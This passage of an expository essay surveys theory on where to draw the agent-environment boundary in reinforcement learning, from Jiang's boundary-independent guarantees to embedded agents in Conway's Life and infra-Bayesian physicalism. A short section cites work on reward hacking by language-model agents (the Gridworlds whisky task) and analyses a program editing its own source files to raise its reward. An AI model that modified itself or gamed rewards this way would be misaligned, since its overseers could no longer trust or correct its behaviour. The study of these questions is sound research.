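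The Bellman error of a function measures how far the function is from satisfying the Bellman equation. In the bandit example there is no next state, so the error is the gap between the predicted and the expected reward. The gap is 0.5 in each context under the first description and 0 under the second. The learner sees the same numbers under both, so it cannot tell which is right by collecting more data. Sutton and Barto had already constructed examples in which a learner cannot determine a single function's Bellman error from any amount of data. Jiang considers this result obvious once one sees that the error depends on the boundary.

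A researcher can estimate a Bellman error by returning to the same state twice and comparing what happens next, but must decide what counts as the same state. Restoring the game's entire memory also restores the random-number generator, so the same action always has the same result. If the researcher instead replays the same actions until the same images have appeared, the next action may have different results.

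Jiang also suggests that the error may be well defined relative to a whole class of functions. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops such a measure, which projects the errors onto a chosen set of functions. Any error that projects to zero no longer affects what the learner does.

### Assumptions that survive a change of boundary

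To obtain a guarantee that is the same under every boundary, Jiang replaces realizability, which requires predictions to be right in each state, with two conditions on one of the candidate functions. The first requires its predictions to be right on average for each mix of situations and actions that could arise when the learner acts on one of its candidates. In the bandit example, a constant prediction of 0.5 meets this condition under both descriptions.

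A learner can still miss a function that is right on average. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is right on average. Another predicts 0.6 in both, which is slightly too high. The average squared error is 0.25 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so a learner that minimises squared error picks the second. The other condition rules this out by requiring any rival's squared error to exceed the valid function's by exactly the average squared distance between the two functions.

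Under these conditions, and a matching one on how well the data cover the candidates' disagreements, the guarantee is 0.5 however the theorist describes the bandit. The guarantee now compares the learner with the policy that follows from the valid candidate function instead of with $v^*$. This seems sensible, because $v^*$ may belong to an agent that can see things the learner can't.

The new conditions are also easier to check, at least in principle. Realizability depends on the expected reward in each individual state, and if every screen in the data appears only once, a reward that depends on the screen in some irregular way looks random. Jiang proves that for any fixed amount of data there are problems in which no algorithm can reliably tell whether realizability holds. His conditions involve only averages over data, which one can estimate by sampling. But they must hold for every candidate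 function and every mix of situations, so checking them exhaustively would take a lot of computation.

The mathematics is harder with more than one step. Jiang studies fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a function to the reward plus the discounted value that its previous function gives to the next state. The classical analysis assumes that $Q^*$ exists and that the Bellman equation holds in every state. Jiang assumes neither, and uses only statements about averages to prove that the candidate functions include one that can replace $Q^*$. The classical guarantee follows as a special case of his.

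Jiang does not want theorists to discard the older analyses, whose stronger assumptions make them easier to work with. He aimed to show that the alternative is possible and to give the conceptual argument some definite mathematics. He concedes that his general test for whether an analysis is independent of the boundary is not perfectly rigorous.

### An expert who sees too much

The choice of boundary has practical consequences when one agent learns by imitating another. Suppose a game has two doors, and behind each is a final choice between button A and button B, only one of which earns a reward of 1. A is the rewarded button half the time behind the left door and 90% of the time behind the right door.

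An expert that can read the game's memory can always press the rewarded button. It gets a reward of 1 whichever door it chooses, so it may always go left. A learner that sees only the screen should go right and press A, for an average reward of 0.9. If it copies an expert that always goes left, it will average 0.5. Giving more weight to the demonstrations with the highest reward doesn't help, because they all got 1.

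This example, with invented numbers, follows a construction Jiang uses to prove that an optimal expert's demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner with a coarser boundary. Jiang connects the result to work by Guo and colleagues, who trained networks to play Atari games by imitating a planner that simulates many possible futures from the current state. Such planners often return to that state by restoring a copy of the game's memory, including its random-number generator, so they can exploit random events that the network can't predict. However, Jiang's proof concerns an extreme case, and he does not measure how much this harms such networks in practice.

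### When moving the boundary changes what a program learns

The Atari program behaves the same under both descriptions because its algorithm doesn't change. In practice, an engineer who moves the boundary may also change how the program trains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines this for safety filters, which replace any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, which then corrects the agent's unsafe proposals, or build it into the policy, so that the agent outputs only safe actions.

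Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value in each state is the same under both designs. This is consistent with Jiang's results, because the filter restricts the agent's actions but hides nothing about the state. The two designs also produce identical updates in a class of algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the values of states.

For algorithms that choose a single action in each state, the two designs differ because learned value functions are rarely accurate. Suppose a filter limits a drone's thrust to 5, so that proposals of 6 and 9 both produce a thrust of 5 and earn the same reward. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate value function is flat between 6 and 9 and gives the program no signal to move its proposal towards the safe range, but errors in a learned value function may happen to leave a useful slope.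 If the filter is part of the policy, the training procedure calculates how the filter's output changes with the proposal. Between 6 and 9 that change is always exactly zero, so the program learns nothing about which way to move.

In tests of one such algorithm on four control tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy on three tasks, and about equally well on the fourth, balancing a pendulum. Markgraf and colleagues then changed the training objectives to penalise large corrections. With the better of two penalties for each task, the design with the filter in the policy did at least as well as the other design, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

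Other agents can be part of the environment too. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers games with several learning agents from the point of view of one of them. If a teammate holds a door open 80% of the time, this agent's environment has a door that is open 80% of the time. As long as the teammates' policies stay fixed during an episode, this description gives the right expected return for every policy the agent might follow. But the teammates learn between episodes, which changes the agent's environment even though the rules of the game stay the same. In the next episode, the door might be open only 60% of the time.

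Malenfant describes this as the boundary moving, but under the definition used here the boundary stays fixed and the environment beyond it changes. These changes limit how long a lesson remains useful. If most successful runs share a pattern, such as finding a key before going to a door, Malenfant can guarantee that this stays true only for a number of episodes inversely proportional to the teammates' learning rate.

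In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better.

An agent's memory can also be outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page knows that she once saw that page unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be deleted from that history without losing any information about what the agent will see next.

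They also trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more total reward when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 weights did without a visible path. Without a path, however, no agent of this type reached the goal with fewer than 256 weights, so the 64-weight agent was a weak comparison. In a more interesting test, each agent left a fading trail as it moved. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as larger agents without one, although they received no reward for leaving or following it.

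### The self-editing program's files

The self-editing program's source files could go on either side of the boundary. They determine what the program does, which is a reason to count them as part of the agent. But they are also data on a disk that the program reads and changes, like a trail on a grid, so a modeller could count them as part of the environment's state.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a simple version of this choice. An agent on its way to some gold can drink whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits these tasks with language models, says the whisky gives a small immediate reward and the desired behaviour is to leave it alone. The 2017 paper treats drinking as self-modification, which the usual strict separation of agent and environment cannot capture. That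 is true if the exploration rate is part of the agent. If the modeller instead makes it part of the environment's state, drinking makes the environment replace 90% of the agent's chosen moves with random ones. An ordinary Cartesian model can represent this, and its optimal policy avoids the whisky if the gold is worth enough.

If the laptop's files are part of the state, the agent is only the interpreter that runs them and any frozen language model they call. Its policy never changes, and editing a file is an ordinary action that changes the state. If the program deletes the file it needs to start, the result is a state in which the interpreter has nothing to run. This model of agency can therefore represent this kind of self-destruction, but it still can't represent damage to the processor that runs the interpreter.

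Suppose again that the program has 10 steps left and can spend one on the edit, which raises its reward from 0.4 to 0.8 a step. A developer has fitted a value function to logs of past runs, half with the old files and half with the new ones. With nine steps left, the old files earn a further 3.6 and the new files earn 7.2. If the value function takes only the user's project as input, it gives the average, 5.4, whichever files are installed. The edit is then valued at 5.4 and a step of ordinary work at 0.4 + 5.4 = 5.8, so work scores higher. If the value function also takes the files as input, the edit is valued at 7.2 and a step of work at 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.0, so the edit scores higher.

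This improvement requires a value function that takes the files as input and evaluates the policy the interpreter actually carries out. The optimal value function already assumes the best keystrokes, so it undervalues the edit, just as AIXI does. Calling the files "state" would not produce the improvement on its own, just as relabelling the shrinking step does nothing for the Atari player.

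## An agent as a region of a cellular automaton

Counting the laptop's files as part of the environment still leaves the machine that runs them outside it. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the environment can read and rewrite an agent's code. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment also runs the code, so nothing is left outside it.

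### Bits on the world's tape

The construction has two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment produces the policy the agent will actually use, which may be the same, slightly altered or useless. The agent no longer needs a separate channel for percepts, because the environment can write information directly into its memory. But a machine outside the environment still runs the code, and it returns the result instantly, however long the computation is.

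When an environment can read the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in every environment. For any given program, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent runs that program and 1 forever if it runs any other. A Cartesian environment can't do this because it has no access to the code.

In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. All that remains is a sequence of agent states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, with the value

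$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the agent's past states into the next one, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one takes no maximum over actions. The programmers choose only the initial state $\pi_1$, which must fit within a fixed number of bits. If an anvil destroys the agent, the later states describe wreckage, and $u$ still assigns a utility to the sequence that includes them, so Yudkowsky's objection to AIXI doesn't apply.

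Orseau and Ring illustrate this with John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of square cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. A grid whose cells all follow one such rule is a cellular automaton. The programmers fill in a small square of cells, which is the agent's initial state. Utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart.

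Suppose the programmers care equally about each of the next ten steps and are considering two squares. The first contains only the heart, which lasts all ten steps if no glider comes and three steps if one does. If the chance of a glider is 60%, the square's expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3, or 5.8. The second square also contains cells that deflect gliders but eventually disrupt the heart themselves, so the heart always lasts eight steps. The programmers should pick the second square, and they don't need to know whether anything in it is observing, planning or acting.

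Such an agent has a definite boundary only at the start. Orseau and Ring note that once the agent interacts with its surroundings, this boundary may quickly blur or disappear, and $\pi_t$ becomes a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function scores. The heart might drift out of its original square. If utility depended on the number of live cells on the whole grid, the window would cover the entire world. Orseau and Ring also describe the world as a Turing machine with one tape set aside for the agent, which the machine reads and writes like any other. In this extreme version, the agent is only some bits on the world's tape. One can ask which part of the world's computation is the agent, or when the agent dies, but the framework doesn't provide answers.

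Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Hibbard objects that the framework provides no way to calculate $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in, because it assumes nothing about what an agent observes. Orseau and Ring admit that they know far too little about $\rho$. They also accept that their framework might be a step backward for narrow AI, since it hides the loop of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easy to reason about. The criticism seems fair. Someone who knew $\rho$ could use the equation to rank initial programs, but the equation gives almost no indication of what the best program would be like.

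### Adding local rules

In December 2025, Alex Lewandowski and four colleagues released *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. It keeps the idea that the world runs the agent but assumes more about the world. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, and should keep adapting to its current situation. Researchers have usually imposed this limit by hand, for example by capping the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues want the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world.

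Lewandowski and colleagues define a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can run any algorithm, like a Turing machine. It is local because each cell's next state depends on a fixed, finite set of neighbours, and every cell follows the same rule. Conway's Game of Life is local by design, and people have shown that it is universal by building Turing machines inside it. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life only to prove that such environments exist, and do not suggest that anyone should program an agent in it.

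Locality gives every region of the world a boundary. Take a 10 × 10 block in Life. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so the block's next state depends only on its own 100 cells and the ring of cells around it. The ring has 12² − 10² = 44 cells. To predict the block two steps ahead, you need a ring two cells wide, because the first ring will itself have changed by then. For a block with sides of $n$ cells and a prediction $k$ steps ahead, the number of outside cells that matter is

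$$(n+2k)^2-n^2=4k(n+k)$$

This gives 96 cells outside the block that matter for two steps and 800 for ten, which is eight times the number of cells inside it.

The ring passes the screening-off test exactly, because once you know the block and its 44 neighbours, no other cell on the infinite grid helps you predict the block's next state. Lewandowski and colleagues compare their boundaries with Markov blankets, which separate variables in a probabilistic model. But every block in Life passes the test, including one full of random debris, so a modeller can't identify agents by locality alone.

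### Recovering the ordinary loop

Lewandowski and colleagues describe an agent as an embedded automaton with three sets of cells. The input cells $X$ hold what the agent observes, the output cells $Y$ hold its actions, and the internal cells $\Theta$ hold its memory, including anything it has learned. One function maps the input and internal state to the output, and another maps them to the next internal state. The world's own rules carry out both functions.

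The main result about boundaries concerns the outside cells that can influence the internal cells within $k$ steps, written $b^k(\Theta)$. If, for some $k$,

$$b^k(\Theta)=X$$

then the usual agent-environment loop reappears. The automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory, and everything else is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a world whose full state the agent cannot see. The input cells then form an agent-environment boundary of the kind Jiang studies. This explains how a Cartesian description can be exactly right for something that is entirely part of its world. In these units, one step of the agent takes $k$ steps of the world.

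The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the 10 × 10 block is the agent's memory, one step of the agent takes one step of the world, and the agent has a strip of ten input cells along its left side. The other 34 cells in the ring around the block can still change its memory. A glider arriving from the right could alter what the agent has learned without passing through its inputs, and the Cartesian description could not represent this. The modeller can meet the condition by counting all 44 cells in the ring as inputs.

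Slow agents need more inputs. If the agent takes ten steps of the world to complete one step of its own, the condition requires all 800 surrounding cells to be input cells. It would be strange for an agent with 100 cells of memory to have a sensor that large.

The outputs are also hard to place. Even with a one-step horizon, a cell just outside the block has neighbours two cells from the block, which are not inputs, so the agent's input and memory don't determine that cell's next state. In Life, the output cells must therefore be on the edge of the block itself, where they can affect the surroundings.

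A shell around the agent's memory cannot satisfy the condition, because the definition of $b^k(\Theta)$ covers every possible state of the grid, including those in which something has already broken the shell. But a shell can make the Cartesian description a good approximation most of the time. Orseau and Ring suggest that our skulls are part of the reason intelligent agents can last in our universe. A pattern in Life might similarly stop most gliders before they reached the memory cells.

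### What the agent can't do

An agent of this kind has a finite number of internal cells, and so a finite number of internal states. In Life, an agent with three cells has eight states, so if its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself. An agent with 100 cells has about 10³⁰ states, so it may take a very long time to start repeating, but it eventually must. An agent with finite memory also cannot check whether every opened bracket is closed in sequences of any length. The world around the agent has no such limit, because the grid is infinite.

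Being embedded limits the agent in two further ways. It has a minimum size, so it can't observe or act on arbitrarily fine details of its world. It may also need several steps of the world to complete one of its own, and then it misses some of what happens in between. Both limits apply however large the agent is, so they provide the capacity limit that Lewandowski and colleagues wanted.

A limit on capacity does not in itself give the agent a reason to keep learning. For that, the researchers propose an objective called interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sequence $x$, and let $K(x\mid y)$ be the length when the program can also read $y$. If $b$ is the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

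$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}})$$

To score highly, an agent must behave in a way that is complicated to describe from scratch but easy to predict from its past. Three sequences of 1,000 binary outputs show how this works, if the inputs are constant and a few bits of overhead don't count:

| Future outputs | Bits without the past | Bits given the past | Interactivity |
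|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An exact repeat of the last 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour. They call this a thesis because it is speculative and philosophical. The agent in the last row of the table is a problem for this thesis, because it has high interactivity but plays the same recording of 1,000 coin tosses on a loop and never adapts to anything.

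An agent's capacity limits its interactivity. Interactivity can't exceed $K(b_{\text{future}})$, because the term subtracted from it is never negative. If the agent generates the whole sequence, a program that simulates the agent will output it, so the sequence can't be much more complex than the agent. An agent that can store 1,000 bits therefore can't have an interactivity much above 1,000. The paper also sketches an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search through possible futures. Its interactivity grows in proportion to its capacity, so extra capacity is always useful.

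However, the definition counts inputs as well as outputs, and inputs may come from outside the agent. If an agent with one bit of memory faces a screen that repeats the same million random bits, its future inputs are complex but easy to predict from its past ones, so its interactivity is about a million. To rule out such cases, the upper bound needs an extra assumption, such as that the agent controls its own inputs.

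Interactivity also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. If they enlarge the 10 × 10 block to 12 × 12, the old ring becomes part of the agent, and the next ring out supplies its inputs. This changes the agent's sequence of inputs and outputs, and may change its interactivity.

### Networks that predict themselves

No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction error instead. They give the agent a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs, then compare two copies of the predictor over the next few steps, one frozen and one that keeps learning. They define interactivity as the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.

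This measure handles the looped recording better than the original definition does. Once the predictor has learned the loop, both copies make the same small errors and the score falls to about zero. To raise it again, the agent must do something new that its predictor can learn.

In the experiments, the agent had no external environment. Its only observation was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step, the policy generated a sequence of ten future actions. The researchers scored both copies of the predictor on this sequence, adjusted the policy once to widen the gap between their errors, and had the agent take an action. The predictor then learned from that action. The policy and the predictor partly compete, because the policy is trained to produce actions that the predictor currently predicts badly but could soon learn to predict well.

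The predictor was linear, meaning it multiplied the latest action by a matrix. The policy was a network of up to four layers and came in two versions. The linear version multiplied its input by one matrix after another, then rescaled the action. The nonlinear version also used ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Networks normally need a nonlinearity like this, because a stack of matrices can't represent anything a single matrix can't.

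The linear policy nevertheless sustained its interactivity, while the nonlinear policy's collapsed. The linear policy's actions formed slowly changing waves, which a fixed linear predictor could track only for a short time. The nonlinear policy's actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot, although the deeper networks' scores also oscillated more. The researchers plotted these results as curves with error bands and did no significance tests.

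The improvement with depth fits the claim that an agent with more capacity can sustain more interactivity, although extra layers don't let a linear network represent more functions. Lewandowski and colleagues say the gain comes from a larger network's ability to change its function more quickly. This is a different kind of capacity from the one in their theory, which is the number of internal states.

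They also acknowledge that the nonlinear policy may have failed partly for technical reasons. Training a four-layer policy over ten future steps means calculating through the equivalent of 40 layers, which can be unstable. The linear predictor may also have favoured the linear policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that nonlinear networks are worse at continual learning in general.

The experiment tests even less of the theory about boundaries, because it has no grid of cells, no local rules and no surrounding world that could damage the agent. The need for continual learning also comes mostly from the objective. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make identical errors, so interactivity is zero by definition. An agent in the same world with a different goal, such as keeping its heart intact, might do well with a fixed policy.

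### Other hands on the laptop's memory

For the self-editing program, the internal cells are the parts of the laptop that hold its source files, log and working memory. The modeller might choose as input cells those that hold the user's messages and the results of commands. The ordinary loop then describes the program exactly only if nothing else can affect the internal cells. If the user edits a source file, a backup tool restores an old one, or a failing disk flips a bit, this condition fails and the recovered boundary is lost.

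The modeller could count everything that can write to those files as an input. This restores the boundary but makes the failing disk a source of observations, even though the program may never detect them. The modeller could instead make the backup tool part of the agent, but then must ask what can write to the backup tool's memory.

A program that wrongly trusts its memory can make serious mistakes. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* studies environments that can rewrite an agent's record of its past. The agent can sometimes prove a record false because it contains an action the agent would not have taken. But an environment can repeatedly cut the record back to an earlier point and change only the last observation, so that every action in it is still one the agent would have taken. If the backup tool restored yesterday's log, the program would find only entries it had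 written itself, and might repeat a day's work.

Orseau and Ring also describe an environment that returns an agent to the same memory state until it takes a different action from the one it took before, and rewards it only when it does. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it is never rewarded. With two actions available, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin is rewarded half the time. Likewise, if the laptop crashes after a bad edit and restores the program exactly as it was, a deterministic program will make the same edit again, while one that chooses at random among several edits may make a different one.

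Hibbard considers it more realistic to give an agent a small secure memory that its environment can neither read nor modify. The agent could store secret keys there for authentication codes, which would let it detect changes to the rest of its memory. If yesterday's log replaced today's, it would still pass this check because its code was valid yesterday. The agent could detect the replacement if the secure memory also kept a count of the log's entries. It could then detect most tampering with its files, provided that the checking code itself was intact.

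## Agents that reason about which computations the world runs

The rules of Conway's Game of Life determine what every cell will do next, but they don't mark any cell as an agent's input. Lewandowski and colleagues choose the input cells themselves. A learner inside the grid receives percepts without knowing which cells produce them, and it can't test a theory about the grid until it guesses which cells those are. Such a guess is a bridge rule, a statement that links physical events to percepts, such as "the top left pixel is bright when the voltage at this point on the chip is high".

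Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn about a world in which its own computations are physical processes. It is part of what Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of embedded world-models. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) illustrates it with an imaginary learner called Cai, which sees only a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta patches. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a 3 × 3 grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the patches show its four neighbours in turn.

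Two theories fit everything Cai has seen. In the first, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, but the physics is messy because neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white, depending on what is on either side of them. In the second, the swap is the only physical law, but the bridge rule has the exception that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The theories predict different colours from here on, so Cai has to decide how much complexity to accept in a bridge rule in exchange for simpler physics.

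Bensinger warns against ignoring the complexity of bridges and against minimizing it above all else. Without a penalty for complicated bridges, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states. Programming in a permanent bridge rule doesn't help either, because the designers aren't certain how the machine's percepts arise from physics, and the hardware may change. If the self-editing program assumed that its input always arrives at a certain memory address, an edit that moved the input elsewhere would make the assumption false.

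Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers what a full statement of the problem would need. A learner should face only worlds that contain its own algorithm, but no one has a satisfactory definition of "contain". It is also unclear how to score a learner when the world can act on its internals, or which prior to use over possible realities. Limiting Solomonoff's method to small worlds makes things worse, because the learner then gives zero probability to every world it could be in. For example, if a learner considers only worlds that compute for at most a million steps per turn, it needs more than a million steps to run through them all, so any world that contains the learner must also exceed the limit.

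Soares also describes a game that no Cartesian environment can represent. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could crack the box and take all ten, but this requires a very long computation, and the box destroys its prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. The reward depends on how much the agent computes before it acts, but a Cartesian environment receives only the action.

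### The price of a bridge rule

Suppose a learner has the right laws of physics, but its camera could be in any of $2^{20}$ places. Specifying one takes 20 bits, so under the universal prior, adding the location cuts the hypothesis's weight by a factor of $2^{20}$.

If the true hypothesis predicts each new bit of the percept with certainty and a rival gives it a probability of 1/2, 20 bits of observation are enough to cancel the true hypothesis's 20-bit handicap. The extra 20 bits raise AIXI's bound on total squared error over an infinite run by only about 14.

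Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, acknowledge this reply but think the length of the bridge rule still matters. They expect the rule to take more bits than the laws of physics, which would undermine the reason for preferring simple hypotheses. The extra bits may also slow practical algorithms much more than Solomonoff induction. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for entering the right 20-bit password, the password adds just 20 bits to the description of the game, but finding it takes about half a million attempts on average.

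A Cartesian learner can also give non-negligible weight to strange hypotheses. "If every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a theory whose basic terms are pixels. If the addition takes 15 bits, the extended theory has 1/32,768 of the ordinary theory's weight, and a learner that has never seen a black screen has no evidence against it. Throwing a towel over the camera could therefore leave the learner unsure whether the laws of physics have changed. In a theory whose basic terms are particles, the same addition would have to describe the camera particle by particle, so its weight would be negligible.

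Kosoy and Appel's most exotic worry is that a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe might simulate the learner's surroundings to influence it. The simulator could give the simulation a very short bridge rule. If that saved 20 bits and everything else were equal, the learner would start out believing it was about a million times more likely to be in the simulation than in the real world. The simulation could then match reality until a false prediction would lead the learner to do something irreversible. This requires the learner to work out a good deal about the simulator's motives, so I would give it less weight than the towel example.

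### Beliefs about physics and programs

Kosoy and Appel want to remove the bridge rule by changing what a hypothesis is about. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a response to the failure of realizability. An agent smaller than its world can't put a probability on every detail, so it holds a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its highest expected loss across the set, where loss is a number the agent tries to keep low.

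For example, suppose the self-editing program knows only that the laptop's disk has a 10% to 40% chance of failing tonight. Making a backup lowers the program's utility by 1, and losing the work lowers it by 5. Without a backup, the worst expected loss is 0.4 × 5, or 2, so the program makes the backup. A program that assigned a probability of exactly 10% would expect to lose only 0.5 and would not make the backup.

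An agent that hasn't run a program may not know its output, so the next step is to include mathematics among the things the agent is uncertain about. Kosoy and Appel define a computational universe as a list that assigns an output to every program. Most such lists contain errors. A physicalist hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a state of the physical world. It describes how the physical world and the outputs of programs are related, without referring to anyone's percepts.

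The bridge transform then determines which computations the world runs. It turns beliefs about pairs into beliefs about triples $(y,\alpha,x)$, where $\alpha$ is a set of computational universes that includes $y$ and whose differences have no effect on the physical world. The world runs a program if every member of $\alpha$ gives that program the same output. If the outputs differ, the physical world doesn't depend on which one is correct, so it doesn't run the program.

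The transform checks a claim about $\alpha$ by replacing $y$ with other computational universes, using any rule, and discarding the cases that fall outside $\alpha$. The remaining beliefs about $y$ and $x$ must still be ones the hypothesis allows. In other words, one can change the facts about programs freely as long as the change doesn't affect physics.

With a single program, the answer reduces to a formula. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The largest probability that the world does not run the program is

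$$1-d_{TV}=1-0.7=0.3$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. One can think of the lamp as ignoring the program 30% of the time and copying its output the other 70%.

An agent with a single probability distribution can't use this method. Kosoy explains in a comment that the transform would then imply that the world runs more or less every program. If the agent is already certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every physical state is consistent with that answer and no other, so the agent can't usefully ask whether the world is computing it.

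### A lever and two rooms

To explain part of the theory, Kosoy uses an agent that can be in either a red room or a green room. This version adds a lever. The agent's code takes the colour of the room as input and outputs 1 or 0. Let Red be the program that runs this code on the input "red", and Green the program that runs it on the input "green". The possible outputs of the two programs give four computational universes, written 00, 01, 10 and 11, with Red's output first. Suppose the true one is 10, so Red outputs 1 and Green outputs 0.

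| World | Lever | Largest set physics can't tell apart | What the world must be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up if Red outputs 1 | 10, 11 | Red |
| B | Up if Green outputs 1 | 00, 10 | Green |
| C | Always up | 00, 01, 10, 11 | Neither |
| D | Two levers, one for each program | 10 | Both |

In world A, the set can't include 00, because the lever is up and would be down if Red output 0. It can include 11, because the lever doesn't depend on Green. So the agent has learned that world A contains a copy of itself looking at a red room, although the hypothesis doesn't describe an eye, a camera or a position. If the red room were one of a million rooms, the agent wouldn't need to know which one it was.

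A world can also run part of a computation. If the lever is up when the two outputs differ, the largest set consists of 01 and 10. The world then determines that the outputs differ, but not what either program outputs.

Suppose the agent cares only about its own experience and gives worlds A and B equal weight. In the red room, outputting 1 gives a loss of 0.2 and outputting 0 gives a loss of 0.6. In the green room, these losses are reversed. The policy "1 on red, 0 on green" has an expected loss of 0.2. Switching to 0 on red raises this to 0.4, entirely because of the loss in world A, since world B doesn't run Red. When its input is "red", the agent can therefore choose as if it were in world A. It gets the benefit of learning from a percept without needing a rule for where percepts come from.

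World C adds the same loss to every policy, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. A theory that predicts the agent's existence therefore counts for more than one that doesn't. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it gives no extra weight to a theory, such as evolution, for explaining that existence.

I wrote the link between the lever and Red into world A by hand. In a realistic hypothesis, it would have to follow from the physics and the construction of the machine. Kosoy and Appel expect physicalist agents to learn faster because they face no penalty for bridge rules, but their paper doesn't prove this. The agent also needs to know its own source code. For a selfish agent, one can rewrite the theory as a Cartesian one with an unusual prior, but that prior has to include the source code, so a highly intelligent Cartesian agent would give it little weight.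 An intelligent physicalist agent likewise gives little weight to Cartesian hypotheses.

Kosoy and Appel prove that when a Cartesian description is accurate, a physicalist agent assigns each policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent would, provided that the agent's computer doesn't run the agent's own code on made-up histories. If it does, a selfish physicalist agent expects to experience those simulated histories.

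The loss doesn't have to be about the agent. Soares had asked how to score an agent whose goal is to make diamonds, when its best theory of the world might describe quantum fields instead of atoms. Kosoy and Appel propose assigning value to computations, which every hypothesis shares. An agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life would look for worlds that run Life's rules on a region containing gliders and on all the earlier cells that led to that region. The same method could apply to diamonds, but Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend it to physics that involves chance.

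### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. In world A, the set containing only 10 also passes the test, so Green might be running too. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because they wanted a closer look at the world to narrow down the possibilities without adding new ones, and someone who examined the lever more closely might discover small features that depend on Green.

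But the agent judges by the worst case. Suppose Red is now a pleasant experience and Green is agony, and the designer specifies the losses in the second column below. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for each state, the agent will act on the highest loss among all states in which the world runs at least the computations it runs in that state.

| What the world runs | Loss the designer specifies | Loss the agent acts on |
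|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Green only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer would rather have an empty world than one that runs both programs, but the agent prefers the world that runs both, because it can't rule out that a seemingly empty world is running the agony alone. In the last column, running an extra program never raises the loss. This is the monotonicity principle, that a world that runs more computations is never worse, other things being equal.

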